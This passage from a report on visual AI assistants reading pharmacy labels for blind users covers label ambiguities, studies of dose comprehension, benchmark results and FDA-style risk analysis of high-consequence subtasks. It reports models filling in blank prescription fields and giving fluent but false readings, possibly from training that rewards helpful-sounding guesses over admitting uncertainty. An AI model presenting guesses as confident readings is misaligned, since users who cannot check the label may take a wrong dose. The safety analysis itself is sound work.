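| IU (international unit) | IV (intravenous) | Wrong route | No abbreviation |
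| Not for intrathecal use | For intrathecal use (into the fluid around the spinal cord) | Wrong route | For intravenous use only |
| MA12 | March or May, and the 12th, December or 2012 | Wrong expiry date | A date without such short forms |

An unnecessary zero after a decimal point, or a missing zero before it, leads to an error when the reader misses the point. For example, "4.0" becomes "40". A zero before the point helps because it warns the reader that a point follows. Reading a dose as ten times too high leads to an overdose, whereas reading a strength as too high can lead to too small a dose.

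Commas cause a similar problem across borders. The FDA recommends a comma in numbers of 1,000 or more, but many European countries use a comma as a decimal point, so someone used to American labels could read "2,5 mg" on an imported box as 25 mg. Strengths written as ratios require a calculation, and people have died after errors in such conversions. For example, epinephrine (adrenaline) labeled 1:1,000 contains 1 g in 1,000 ml, or 1 mg per ml.

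An exact transcription can pass these hazards on to the user. If the label has ".4 mg" and the phone reads out "point four", a kettle or a passing lorry can drown out "point". "Zero point four milligrams" is safer, even though the zero is not on the label. Saying units in full also avoids the confusion between µg and mg, although "micrograms" and "milligrams" still sound similar.

### Understanding the instruction

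In a study published in 2006, Terry Davis, Michael Wolf and colleagues showed five prescription pill and liquid bottles to 395 adults at three US clinics that served mostly poor patients, and asked how they would take each medicine. California Healthline's *Patient Safety* reports that 46.3% misunderstood at least one label. Even among people with adequate literacy, 37.7% did.

One bottle was labeled "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily." The researchers asked participants to state the instruction and then show how many tablets they would take in a day. According to HealthDay's *Prescription Labels Often Misunderstood by Patients*, 70.7% of those with low literacy stated it correctly, but only 34.7% could show the right number, four. The most common wrong answer was two, half the prescribed amount, Wolf said in Northwestern University's *Study Finds Many Patients Don’t Understand Their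 Prescription Medicine Labels* (2006).

Wolf attributed the difficulty to awkward wording rather than arithmetic. The hardest label was "Take 1 teaspoon 3 times a day for 7 days", which has three numbers that a reader can mix up. Some participants also confused a teaspoon with a tablespoon, which holds three times as much. Clinicians often check understanding by asking patients to repeat an instruction, but many of these patients would have been able to repeat the label without understanding it.

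Of the 374 wrong answers, 80% concerned the dose or its frequency. In about 6%, the person could not find the instruction, and in about 3%, they admitted that they could not read it. The researchers excluded people with severe visual impairment, so those low figures are weak evidence about legibility for people who use visual assistants. They do show that accurate text alone would not have prevented most of the errors.

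Patients also struggle with warnings and technical terms. In *Low literacy impairs comprehension of prescription drug warning labels*, Davis, Wolf and Bass (2006) concluded from interviews that poor readers understand warnings less well, including both one-step warnings, such as "take with food", and longer ones. In *Health Literacy Level and Comprehension of Prescription and Nonprescription Drug Information*, 375 participants did not understand about a fifth of the words they were shown from over-the-counter labels. One of the difficult terms was "enteric coating", which protects a tablet from stomach acid. An assistant that can explain such terms gives patients information that the printed label lacks.

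### Teaspoons and millilitres

Americans have traditionally measured children's liquid medicines in teaspoons. A medical teaspoon is 5 ml, but kitchen spoons vary widely. In *Unit of measurement used and parent medication dosing errors* (2014), Yin, Dreyer and colleagues observed 287 parents whose children had received a liquid medicine in an emergency department. They counted a measurement as wrong if it was more than 20% off. Among parents who thought in teaspoons or tablespoons, 42.5% mismeasured the dose they meant to give, compared with 27.6% of those who used only millilitres. The study did not assign units at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

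A later trial dealt with that weakness. In *Effect of Medication Label Units of Measure on Parent Choice*, Yin, Parker and colleagues randomly assigned 2,110 parents to labels and measuring tools with different combinations of units. They showed the parents pictures of spoons, cups, droppers and syringes, and asked which would let them give the right amount. Of the parents whose label mentioned teaspoons, 27.7% chose a kitchen spoon, compared with 8.3% of those whose label gave only millilitres.

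Adding millilitres next to the word "teaspoon" did not significantly help, perhaps because people looked for the familiar word. Fewer parents chose a kitchen spoon when the label used "tsp" instead of "teaspoon". The child in this exercise was imaginary and the kitchen spoons came first on the page, so the percentages may differ at home. Neither limitation explains the difference between the groups, since everyone saw the same pictures.

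The parents in the trial also measured nine doses each with syringes and a cup. Yin, Parker and Sanders (2016) report in *Liquid medication errors and dosing tools* that about 84% made at least one error, and 21% measured more than double the dose at least once. Syringes led to fewer errors than cups, particularly for small doses. MDedge, a news service for doctors, describes a further experiment in which 83.5% of parents made an error. Large errors were more common with text-only instructions and with labels that used both units. Giving parents a tool that closely matched the size of the dose brought the biggest improvement.

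Someone who reads "5 ml" correctly can still measure the wrong dose with a household spoon. Buying a purpose-made spoon may not solve the problem. *Quantifying household liquid medicine dosing errors in Sri Lanka* found substantial inaccuracies in measuring cups and commercial graduated spoons as well as household spoons.

### Clearer wording

After the 2006 study, Wolf and others developed labels that name the time of each dose. "Take 1 tablet twice daily" becomes "Take 1 tablet in the morning and 1 tablet at bedtime." The system, called the Universal Medication Schedule, uses four standard times and puts each dose on its own line. In tests with hypothetical prescriptions, people understood these labels better than the usual ones.

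In *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence*, Wolf, Davis and colleagues tested redesigned labels on 845 patients who were taking their own medicines for diabetes or high blood pressure. The changes included larger type and more white space. After nine months, 85.9% of patients with the new labels could explain how to take all their medicines correctly, compared with 77.4% of those with standard labels. The improvement was significant among English speakers but not Spanish speakers, and only about half of the patients were still in the study at nine months.

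Understanding the label better did not lead patients as a whole to take their medicines more reliably, although those with limited literacy did improve. People skip doses for reasons that no label can fix, such as cost and side effects. Other results are mixed. *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions* describes a pilot trial with 76 hospital patients that found no significant benefit overall, but patients who said they had trouble understanding instructions did better with the clearer labels. Drug Topics' *Can Patient-Centered Prescription Labels Increase Medication Adherence?* (2023) reports on a newer study that linked patient-centred labels to better adherence.

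### Exact words and paraphrases

The research on teaspoons shows the danger of having an assistant always put instructions into plain language. The assistant might turn "Give 5 ml" into "Give one teaspoon" because that sounds friendlier. The conversion is correct, but it removes the unit that made parents less likely to measure with a kitchen spoon.

Pharmacies have already changed the units of a dose without any AI. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that bottle labels often gave the dose in teaspoons even when the doctor had prescribed it in millilitres. A summary can also lose other safeguards. Shortening "Take once a week, on Monday" to "Take one weekly" on a methotrexate label removes the day, and seeing "Monday" might have stopped a patient from taking another tablet on Tuesday.

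Rewording a label can also add information that isn't on it. Replacing "twice daily" with "at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m." resembles what the clearer labels do, but the pharmacist who writes those labels knows the prescription, while an assistant has only a photo. If the assistant presents the times as part of the label, it has misread the label, even if the times are sensible.

A cautious design would read the dose instruction word for word, with its original units, and then offer an explanation that the user can distinguish from the instruction. For "Take two tablets twice daily", the assistant could add that this makes four tablets a day, the step that many patients in the 2006 study got wrong. It is uncertain whether listeners would benefit as readers did. The trials by Yin, Wolf and their colleagues used printed labels and excluded people with poor sight, and someone who hears an instruction once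 cannot look back at it while counting out tablets.

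## How often AI misreads labels, and in what ways

A visual assistant can read out an ambiguous label word for word and leave the user unsure what it means, or it can misread a clear one. How often it misreads a clear label depends on the photo, the model and the question. The tests closest to the case of the two pharmacy bottles used grocery products, handwritten prescriptions or models that companies have since replaced, so they don't establish a single error rate for medicine labels in late 2026.

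### How a model turns a photo into words

When the woman photographs a bottle, the model's image encoder divides the picture into small patches and converts each into a list of numbers representing what it contains, such as part of a letter or an edge of orange plastic. The language part of the model uses these numbers and her question to produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Older systems encoded the picture and the question separately, then merged the results to predict an answer, according to *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification*, a study of label reading for older people in Thailand. Many newer systems process both in a single network.

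An AI can get a number wrong at any stage of reading a label. Blur or glare may obscure a digit before the model receives the photo. Small print may cover so few pixels that the encoder's output no longer distinguishes a 1 from a 7. Even when the digits are clear, the part of the model that writes the answer can choose the wrong number, for instance by giving the quantity as the strength. Errors can also carry over into follow-up questions, because the model usually works from the conversation so far as well as the photo. VisionPal sent the image and the whole chat history with each new question, so a mistake in the first answer could affect the third.

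At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the photo, the question and the words it has already produced, then picks one, usually among the most likely. It learned these probabilities from large amounts of text and captioned images, so they reflect what such text usually says as well as what the photo shows. The answer depends mostly on the photo when the photo is sharp, but if a digit is smudged, the model can fill in the one that usually appears in similar text.

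Suppose the first digit of a strength ending in "00 mg" is blurred. Its shape alone makes a 2 twice as likely as a 1, but in the training data this drug appeared at 100 mg nine times as often as at 200 mg. Together, these give odds of 9 to 2 in favour of 100 mg, or about 82%, even though the image looks more like 200 mg. The numbers are invented and a model doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training it to produce likely text pushes it towards the same result.

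A guess like this is usually right, but it fails for people whose prescription is unusual. If AI guesses dosing frequencies the same way, it is more likely to misread a smudged "weekly" as "daily" than the reverse, because most tablets are taken daily. Low-dose methotrexate, which is taken weekly, is one of the exceptions.

In *HumanSightBench*, a test of visual perception, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked models to copy the text from a jagged bubble of the kind that comics use for shouting. The letters were "cirto". OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three tries, and so did three models from other companies. Su and colleagues call this prior substitution, meaning that the expected word replaces the written one. They caution that their examples do not establish what causes it or how common it is.

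### Errors that sound normal

Older text recognition relied more on the shapes of characters than vision-language models do, and less on which words were likely to appear on a label. Its errors were often garbled text such as "l0O rng", which sounds wrong when a screen reader speaks it. A vision-language model that misreads a dose is more likely to give a wrong but plausible one, such as "100 milligrams", in a sentence as fluent as a correct reading.

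Garg and colleagues give examples of both kinds of failure from their test of product photos. One photo showed the rotated lid of a pod of Bigelow lemon herbal tea. Meta's Llama 3.2 read the brand as "BIGZIONY". Molmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, described a blue box of Land O'Lakes butter and listed its weight, its slogans and a Minnesota postcode, none of which were in the photo. A listener might well question "BIGZIONY" but would have less reason to doubt the butter description, which sounds like a careful transcription.

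Software can also fail by giving no answer rather than a wrong one. *Clinical Validation of a Handheld Deep Learning Tool* reports on a tool that identifies glaucoma medicines from photos, partly by processing the text on the bottle. Across 11 eye-drop products, the text method was right for 826 of 1,088 photos and returned "no match" for the other 262, about a quarter of the total. It never named the wrong drug. Its accuracy ranged from 54% for one product to 94% for another. Such a tool covers only the medicines its developers have added, so it would not help someone read a letter or a food label.

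### Photos that blind people take

*Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (2020) describes 39,181 photos that blind people sent to VizWiz, an app where remote human helpers described pictures and answered questions. The photographers could not check their pictures, so the collection includes flaws that occur in ordinary use, such as blur, bad framing and poor light.

Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019), in *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users of a Visual Question Answering Tool*, examined 265 photos sent to VizWiz that showed medicine packages and judged only 46% legible. Of the 265, 40% clearly showed what information the user wanted, 40% had little background clutter, and only 6% contained complete information.

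The gap between 46% and 6% matters for anyone designing an assistant. A sharp photo of the front of a box may show the drug's name and strength while the directions are on the back. For most of these photos, even a perfect reader would have needed another picture, and an assistant that answered anyway would have been guessing. The photos date from 2019 or earlier. Phone cameras have improved since, and live guidance like Google's may raise the share of usable pictures, so the 46% figure is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is now.

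The AI tools of that period also had trouble reading text on curved bottles. In a 2021 study, Granquist and colleagues tested Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable camera that reads text aloud. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues report that the tools in that study identified 100% of the words in flat printed material such as magazines but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. The result is now outdated, because vision-language models have since replaced or supplemented the recognisers that Granquist's team tested.

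Researchers who take the photos themselves avoid most of these difficulties. For *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications*, the research team photographed the outer packaging of 20 medicines in July 2024 and asked the model what each was and how to use it. Such a test measures what a model knows and can read from a good picture, but not how well it can read a bottle that is half out of the frame.

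### Four models and 1,859 product photos

Garg and colleagues tested four models on photos taken by blind people. They selected 1,859 VizWiz pictures of packaged products, of which 729 had no flaws and 1,130 had at least one, such as blur, bad framing or rotation. Each model captioned every picture, and the researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety, so "a can of beans" was not enough for light red kidney beans.

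| Photos | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 729 | 98.4% | 95.9% | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| One flaw | 460 | 83.0% | 78.5% | 56.3% | 48.7% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.3% | 66.4% | 35.7% | 27.9% |
| All flawed photos | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.3% | 44.1% | 36.4% |

Newer models have replaced all four, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher. The pattern of more errors on flawed photos is more likely to last than the exact percentages. GPT-4.1 gave about 60 correct captions for each wrong one on flawless photos, but fewer than four when blur was the only flaw. Most of the flawed photos had more than one flaw, so a developer who tests blur and rotation separately will miss the most common case.

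The researchers also kept a photo only if at least three of five crowd workers could describe it, and dropped any product they could not identify themselves. The models' errors were therefore mostly ones that a sighted helper would have avoided. Including photos that people could not make out would have given worse results or, with a cautious model, more abstentions.

Small changes in a photo could determine whether a model identified a product correctly. Three models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a medicine that loosens mucus, in a picture that was blurred, rotated 90 degrees, and missing half of the "M". The same three got it right in a second picture that was still blurred and rotated but showed the whole "M". Someone who can't see the screen can't tell which of the two pictures she has taken.

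Wrong captions were often plausible descriptions of another product. GPT-4.1 correctly identified a blurred can of kidney beans, while the other three models reported strawberries in syrup, tomato soup and turkey chili. However, filling in missing details also produced correct answers. When the frame cut off part of the packaging, GPT-4.1 and Gemini identified Tide Pods, a laundry detergent, from "Tid" and "DS". But none of the four models identified a pack of Sprite Zero when the word "Sprite" was missing. They reported Dr Pepper or Pepsi instead. Training a model never to fill in missing details would prevent correct answers like Tide Pods as well as errors like Pepsi.

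Curved labels alone did not reduce GPT-4.1's accuracy. It identified 98.5% of products with rounded labels in good photos. The problem Granquist's team found may remain, though, because they counted words and Garg's team counted products. An AI can identify a can from its logo and familiar colour even when the print continues out of sight around the side. One of Garg's survey respondents complained that their AI tool would not read all the instructions on rounded bottles such as eye drops.

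The test also leaves out the most important information on a medicine label. It did not score strengths or doses, and the researchers say they could not reliably code expiry dates. The logo, colours and shape of the pack all help identify a brand, but the difference between 1 mg and 5 mg may depend on one character. The score for strengths could therefore be much lower than the 98% for recognising products in good photos, or conceivably higher, since printed digits are a small set of simple shapes.

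People who use these tools notice missing information more often than made-up information. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, respondents rated how often they met each kind of error, from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Captions that left out critical information averaged 3.8, and completely made-up captions averaged 2.7. Since a false detail is harder to notice than a missing one, the true gap may be smaller than the ratings suggest. One respondent's assistant identified canned pears as peaches, and her husband is severely allergic to peaches.

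### Questions about text in the diary study

The two-week diary study with VisionPal is closer to home use, because participants photographed what they liked and asked what they wanted to know. The app ran on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since superseded. Its error rates date from late 2024 and should not be used as estimates for a current assistant.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found nothing false in 91.8% of the first descriptions. But they had told the model to keep to one sentence, and they counted false statements, not omissions. "A white pharmacy bottle with a printed label" would count as accurate even though it doesn't tell the user which tablets she is holding.

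Accuracy was much lower once participants asked for details. The researchers judged that 549 of the follow-up questions could be answered from the photo. VisionPal answered 57% of those correctly and gave false information for 22%. Most of the rest were partial answers or abstentions. It did best on visual features such as the colour of a shirt, with 77% correct, and identified objects correctly 58% of the time.

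Questions about text and graphics were the most common and the most error-prone. Of 156 such questions, VisionPal declined 28, and ten got no response or an irrelevant one. It answered the other 118, and 54 of those answers were partly or wholly false (46% of answers, or 35% of all 156 questions). Poor photos can't explain most of these errors, because the researchers had already set aside questions that the photo could not answer.

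The errors were frequent where a number had to be exact, as with oven temperatures, cooking times and medicine dosages. The paper's example of a dosage error is a confusion of 100 mg with 200 mg. The paper does not give the figure on the label, so the user might have taken too much or too little. It also does not count medicine labels separately, so the 54 false answers cover addresses and recipes as well as doses.

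The model described photos well but did badly on questions about them, partly because the questions were harder. People ask about details that the first description lacks. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings also contributes, though their study did not test this. Raters tend to prefer a helpful-sounding answer to "I'm not sure", which may teach a model to guess. VisionPal also gave the model no instructions about uncertainty, and a commercial app with a more careful prompt might have produced fewer false answers.

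Participants' trust did not reflect these error rates. Of 446 rated entries, only 26 received one of the two lowest trust scores, while 109 received the highest. Each rating covered a whole entry, which often included an accurate first description, so the ratings can't be matched to individual false answers. In the researchers' earlier diary study, which used an older captioning model, only 32% of the 316 descriptions matched what a person would have given, and participants trusted the model "a little". Descriptions have since improved greatly and trust has risen with them, but users have had little chance to learn to trust the same app less when it reads out a number.

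The sample was small, and all 20 participants already used visual assistants. One participant submitted 62 entries, while another submitted five. The researchers had also sensibly asked participants not to base critical decisions on the app alone, which may have kept some medicine labels out of the data.

### Newer models on prescriptions

Models have improved quickly since then. On HumanSightBench, GPT-6 Astra solved 65.6% of the questions, compared with 37.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the questions about recognising characters, the score rose from 19.6% to 53.9%. The scores are low because Su and colleagues chose questions that people find easy and removed those that models already answered well. However, a model got credit if any one of its three tries was right, which raises the scores. The scores are useful for comparing models but are little help in estimating how often either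 would misread an ordinary label.

*RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 200 real prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics, three times each. The models had to return every item in a fixed format. The medicine section had fields for the drug's name, active ingredient, form, frequency and duration, and whether to take it with food.

The researchers scored this section by combining precision (P), the share of a model's entries that were right, with recall (R), the share of the sheet's entries that the model recovered. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), so a model with 60% precision and 50% recall would score about 55%. They also counted how often each model filled in a field that the doctor had left blank, and how often it left out a hard-to-read field that a human annotator had recovered.

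| Model | Score on the medicine section | Blank fields the model filled in | Hard-to-read fields it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 57.8% | 7.4% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.1% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49.5% | 8.7% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.1% | 20.7% | 19.9% |

Even these models, tested in September 2026, are already behind the strongest ones of December. The first column of scores is also a poor guide to printed labels, because the prescriptions were handwritten and a near miss in the medicine section earned no credit. The blank fields are more relevant to a visual assistant, because a model that gives a value for an empty field has misread the sheet, and bad handwriting can't be the cause.

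The two models that attempted the most hard-to-read fields also filled in the most blanks. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the result should worry developers who plan to make an assistant more helpful by having it attempt more. Among the invented medicine entries, wrong active ingredients for real products were more common than drugs that were not on the sheet. Doctors often write only the brand name, so the model has to supply the ingredient from memory. The same error could hide an ingredient shared by two cold remedies if the photos show only the front of each box.

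### Tracing an error to its source

A final score does not show which stage of processing went wrong. Jayaraman (2026), in *Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?*, investigated this by running the same 49 photos of 15 made-up prescriptions through different versions of a phone app. In the first version, text-recognition software read the sheet, a small language model picked out the medicines, and fixed rules removed anything the recognised text did not support.

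This version found only 8% of the medicines. On the handwritten sheets it found none, and a better language model would have barely helped, because 43 of the 45 medicines never reached the model in readable form. Much of the trouble came from a fault in how the app cropped sloping lines of writing. On the typed sheets, most of the text reached the language model, but the model chose the wrong part of it, so a better camera would have helped little.

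The fixed rules reduced the number of times the app named a drug that was not on the prescription from 45 to one, without removing any correct medicine. Some of the invented drugs came from the clinic's name or from the app's own instructions, which included a fictional drug, "ZolvaX", as an example.

One of the rules, however, introduced errors. It replaced the model's frequency and duration with numbers found within 50 characters of the drug's name, and sometimes those numbers belonged to the medicine on the next line. This rule caused seven of the eight errors in frequency or duration on correctly named medicines. Each wrong number did appear on the sheet, so checking only that it was somewhere in the text would not have caught the error.

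In November 2026 Jayaraman corrected the cropping and replaced the small language model with a larger vision-language model that read the prescription lines directly from the image. The new version found every medicine on the typed sheets and 20 of the 45 on the handwritten ones, and it did not list any drugs that were absent from the sheets. It took 61 seconds per photo, up from about 12. The perfect score on typed sheets is encouraging for printed labels, but it comes from only six flat sheets, which were also used to develop the app, and all the photos were taken with one phone.

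### One wrong answer or the same one every day

Most tests ask each question once, but someone who takes a daily medicine may photograph the same bottle many times. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency with 544 simple questions in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly across repeated tries, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models now available.

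Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. The questions were not about medicine labels, and the researchers built each group from a question that at least one model had got wrong. The scores therefore can't be used to estimate how often models misread pharmacy labels, but they show that a model can answer a simple question correctly once and get it wrong another time.

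The risk to a user depends greatly on whether errors occur at random or recur on particular labels. Suppose an assistant reads strengths with 97% accuracy and the woman photographs the same bottle every morning for 30 days. If each reading has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that she hears at least one wrong strength is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. She hears the right strength on the other mornings, so the change may make her suspicious. If the errors recur on particular labels, the assistant always misreads three labels in a hundred and never misreads the rest. She then has a 97% chance of hearing no error all month and a 3% chance of hearing the same wrong strength every day.

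Real errors include both misreadings that another try can fix and misreadings that persist. A new photo may correct an error caused by glare, and a second picture of the Mucinex box corrected one caused by a badly placed "M". The misreading "Grito" persisted, with four models giving it on every try. In an earlier round of the same benchmark, all eight models failed all three tries on 37% of the questions about a text's content, although Su and colleagues had selected those questions for difficulty.

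For many medicines, persistent errors, where the AI misreads a label the same way each time, are more dangerous than one-off errors, since the poison-centre records link longer exposure to worse outcomes. They are also harder to notice, because repeated readings agree. Either kind of error can produce the same single-try score of 97%, so to tell them apart a developer has to photograph each test label many times and record which wrong answers recur.

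## How to find the high-consequence subtasks in a general assistant

Companies that make insulin pumps or injector pens have to work out in advance which user errors could injure someone. In a use-related risk analysis, they go through each thing a user does with the device and identify what could go wrong and how much harm would follow. The developer of a visual assistant can use the same method to find high-consequence subtasks, those in which acting on a wrong answer could cause serious injury.

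### Use-related risk analysis

The analysis begins with who will use the device and where. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) lists sight, hearing, touch, memory and experience among the things to consider, along with lighting and noise. The International Electrotechnical Commission's usability standard, IEC 62366-1 (2015), sets out a similar process and gives the example of people with diabetes, who often have both poor sight and a poor sense of touch. They may not be able to tell tablets apart by feel.

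Next, the team breaks the use of the device into tasks. FDA's example is a home blood glucose meter, which involves seven tasks: insert a test strip, prick a finger, apply the blood, wait, read the number, interpret it, and decide what to do. For each task, the team asks what errors a user might make, in what circumstances, and what harm each error could do.

FDA's *Purpose and Content of Use-Related Risk Analyses* (2024), a draft guidance for drugs and drug-device combinations, compares two errors in using an injector pen. FDA classes removing the cap as a non-critical task because a user who fails on the first try gets the medicine a little late, which does no significant harm when the drug's timing is not important, as here. It classes holding the button down for ten seconds as critical because a user who lets go early gets only part of the dose, and even one such error may let symptoms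 return.

For medical devices, a critical task is a user task that could cause serious harm to the patient or user if someone does it wrongly or not at all. For drug-device combinations, the 2024 draft uses a wider definition that omits the word "serious". A developer of a visual assistant has good reason to keep the word, because almost any wrong answer about a medicine could do some harm.

In August 2026, FDA revised its 2016 human factors guidance for medical devices for the first time. *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (Emergo by UL, 2026) reports that the focus on critical tasks is unchanged. The consultancy Research Collective notes that the new version defines terms such as "serious harm" and "use-related risk analysis". A companion guidance from May 2026 covers what manufacturers should send to FDA. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device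 Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) presents the table that FDA now recommends. It has a row for every task, critical or not, and columns for the possible error, the hazardous situation, the harm, its severity, whether the task is critical, the safeguards, and how the manufacturer will test those safeguards. Manufacturers should update the table as they discover new risks.

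These documents cover medical devices, and FDA's guidance isn't binding even on device makers. Advice specific to AI is still at an early stage. DIN's *Medical devices*, a page from the German standards body, lists an international project, begun on 3 August 2026, to apply the usability standard to devices that use AI.

A visual assistant also differs from a glucose meter in where the dangerous error comes from. The FDA and IEC definitions of "use error" both exclude results caused solely by a device failure. Someone who swallows the wrong tablet because her phone misread the label has used the phone as its maker expected, so a list of user errors would omit the misreading. The table therefore needs to include the assistant's wrong answers as well as the user's mistakes, such as hearing "fifteen" as "fifty".

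### The failure-mode score and its flaw

Failure mode and effects analysis is one common way to work through such a table. A team that might include a patient, a clinician, an engineer and a human factors specialist thinks of ways in which each step could fail and what would follow. Many teams then rate each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales:

- severity, where 10 is death
- occurrence, where 10 is an error that happens very often
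- detectability, where 10 is an error that almost nobody would notice before it did harm

A high detectability rating means the failure is hard to detect, so a high number is bad on all three scales. The team multiplies the ratings to get a score between 1 and 1,000 and deals with the highest scores first.

Suppose one error could kill but is rare and fairly easy to notice. With ratings of 10, 1 and 2, it scores 20. Another does moderate harm, happens more often and is slightly harder to notice. With ratings of 4, 4 and 3, it scores 48. A team working down the list would fix the moderate error first, and if it stopped at a score of 40, it would never reach the fatal one.

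Multiplying the ratings treats them as amounts, but they are only ranks. Death rates 10 and a moderate injury 4, but death isn't two and a half times as bad as a moderate injury. The three ratings can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different scores, so very different dangers can tie. An error with ratings of 2, 5 and 2 also scores 20, although it does almost no harm.

The ranking can also depend on a guess. If the team had rated the fatal error 3 for occurrence, it would have scored 60 and ranked first. IEC warns that there is no validated way to predict how likely a person is to make a given error. Detectability depends on the user. A sighted team might rate a mix-up between two bottles 2 because anyone would see it, but a blind user might have so little chance of noticing that the rating should be 9. That change alone raises the fatal error's score from 20 to 90.

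Device makers choose critical tasks by severity first. The FDA considers severity more meaningful than probability for use errors, partly because many errors are discovered only by watching people use the device. The IEC lets manufacturers test every hazardous scenario or select scenarios by the severity of the possible harm. It accepts scores that combine severity and probability only when data support the probabilities. Fiala and Maiorana's table has a column for severity but none for occurrence. How often an error happens can still help a developer decide which critical task to work on first.

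The main objection to selecting subtasks by severity is that it selects too many. *FDA's human factors draft draws fire for introduction of critical task concept* (McCarty, 2023) reports that several observers, including a trade group for device makers, objected to the draft of the companion guidance that FDA published in December 2022. They said the concept of a critical task would greatly expand the need for user studies. FDA responded by adding a step between finding a critical task and asking for test results, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026). In that step, the manufacturer considers how complex the device is, its history of use, and whether existing safeguards are adequate. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of a new single-use blood lancet. It has critical tasks, but FDA doesn't need new test results because the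 device is simple and much like lancets that have been on sale for years.

The objection is stronger for a general assistant, because a determined analyst can connect almost any wrong answer to a death. Someone told that a black coat is white might wear it on an unlit road. A workable rule is to count only injuries that could result from acting on the answer in the ordinary way, without a further unlikely event. The developer also doesn't have to refuse a subtask marked as high-consequence. Like the lancet, it may need no new limit if good safeguards are already in place.

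### A bottle of weekly methotrexate

Suppose a blind woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes 20 mg of methotrexate every Monday and one folic acid tablet on each of the other six days. The methotrexate label has the drug's name, "10 mg tablets", "Take 2 tablets once a week, on Monday" and "Quantity: 8", a four-week supply. A sticker on the back reads "Do not take if pregnant." The methotrexate and folic acid bottles feel the same. The error types in the table come from the NCC MERP taxonomy.

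| Subtask | Misreading | Error type | Possible harm | How she might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which bottle is this? | "Folic acid" | Wrong drug | She takes methotrexate on the six days when she should take the vitamin | The tablets feel different, or the other bottle is "folic acid" too |
| What strength? | 2.5 mg for 10 mg | Wrong strength; improper dose | She works out that 20 mg is eight tablets and takes 80 mg | She remembers taking two, or finds the bottle empty |
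| How many? | "Take 8" | Improper dose | She takes 80 mg at once | The same signs |
| How often? | "Once a day" | Improper dose | She takes 20 mg every day | She remembers "Monday", or runs out after four days |
| When does it expire? | 2028 for 2025 | Deteriorated drug | The tablets may be weaker and her arthritis may flare up | Probably nothing until it does |
| Any warnings? | "No warnings" | Monitoring error | She takes it while pregnant, which can cause miscarriage or birth defects | She remembers her doctor's advice |

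Misreading the frequency is especially dangerous because "once a day" sounds normal and she would repeat the error. In its 2024 draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider repeated errors as well as single ones. It also mentions drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, for which the gap between a helpful and a harmful dose is small. Running out of tablets would alert her, but by then she would have taken 80 mg in four days, slightly more than the patient with the blistering rash had taken in five.

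Misreading the medicine's name can cause much the same overdose. Even if the phone reads the rest of the label correctly, she may believe the bottle holds folic acid, follow the folic acid schedule from memory, and never ask for the directions. So reading the name is a high-consequence subtask even for someone who knows how to take each of her medicines.

After her doctor changes the dose by phone, she might work out the number of tablets from the strength, so a misread strength could give her the wrong number. The misreading "Take 8" could come from the quantity on the same label. FDA has seen this kind of mix-up with printed boxes. Either error would empty the bottle, and she would probably notice straight away, but only after taking the tablets.

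Expiry is the only one of the six that a developer could reasonably leave unmarked, because a somewhat weaker tablet is unlikely to cause serious injury here. For an adrenaline pen, expiry would need to be marked. The warning is a harder case because her doctor has probably told her about pregnancy, so she may not depend on the label. Selecting by severity still means marking it, since a confident "no warnings" could mislead her or a relative who borrows the phone.

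A sighted team is most likely to get the last column of the table wrong. FDA calls tasks that depend on understanding information in the labelling "knowledge tasks", and notes that evaluators generally test them by asking questions, because watching people doesn't reveal what they have understood. A developer could give blind volunteers mock bottles of dummy tablets, let them use an assistant that sometimes misreads a label, and ask what they would take and when. Their answers would show whether they question a "200" that should have been "100".

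In a hypothetical example from FDA, a patient takes one tablet a day for three days, two a day for two days, then four a day for five days. Departing from the schedule could lead to an overdose that damages the liver, so the manufacturer designs a blister pack to help the patient follow the schedule. Someone who reads the pack through a phone might lose that guidance, because it depends partly on the layout.

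### Finding subtasks without a list

The maker of a glucose meter can cover nearly all of the device's uses by listing seven tasks. A general assistant accepts any photo and any question, so its developer has to find out what people use it for.

Request logs are the obvious place to look, if users have agreed to have them reviewed. The written question alone is often no help, because "What does this say?" could refer to a birthday card or a bottle of morphine. An analyst needs the photo, or at least a description of it, and should record the object, the information the person wanted and, if possible, why they wanted it.

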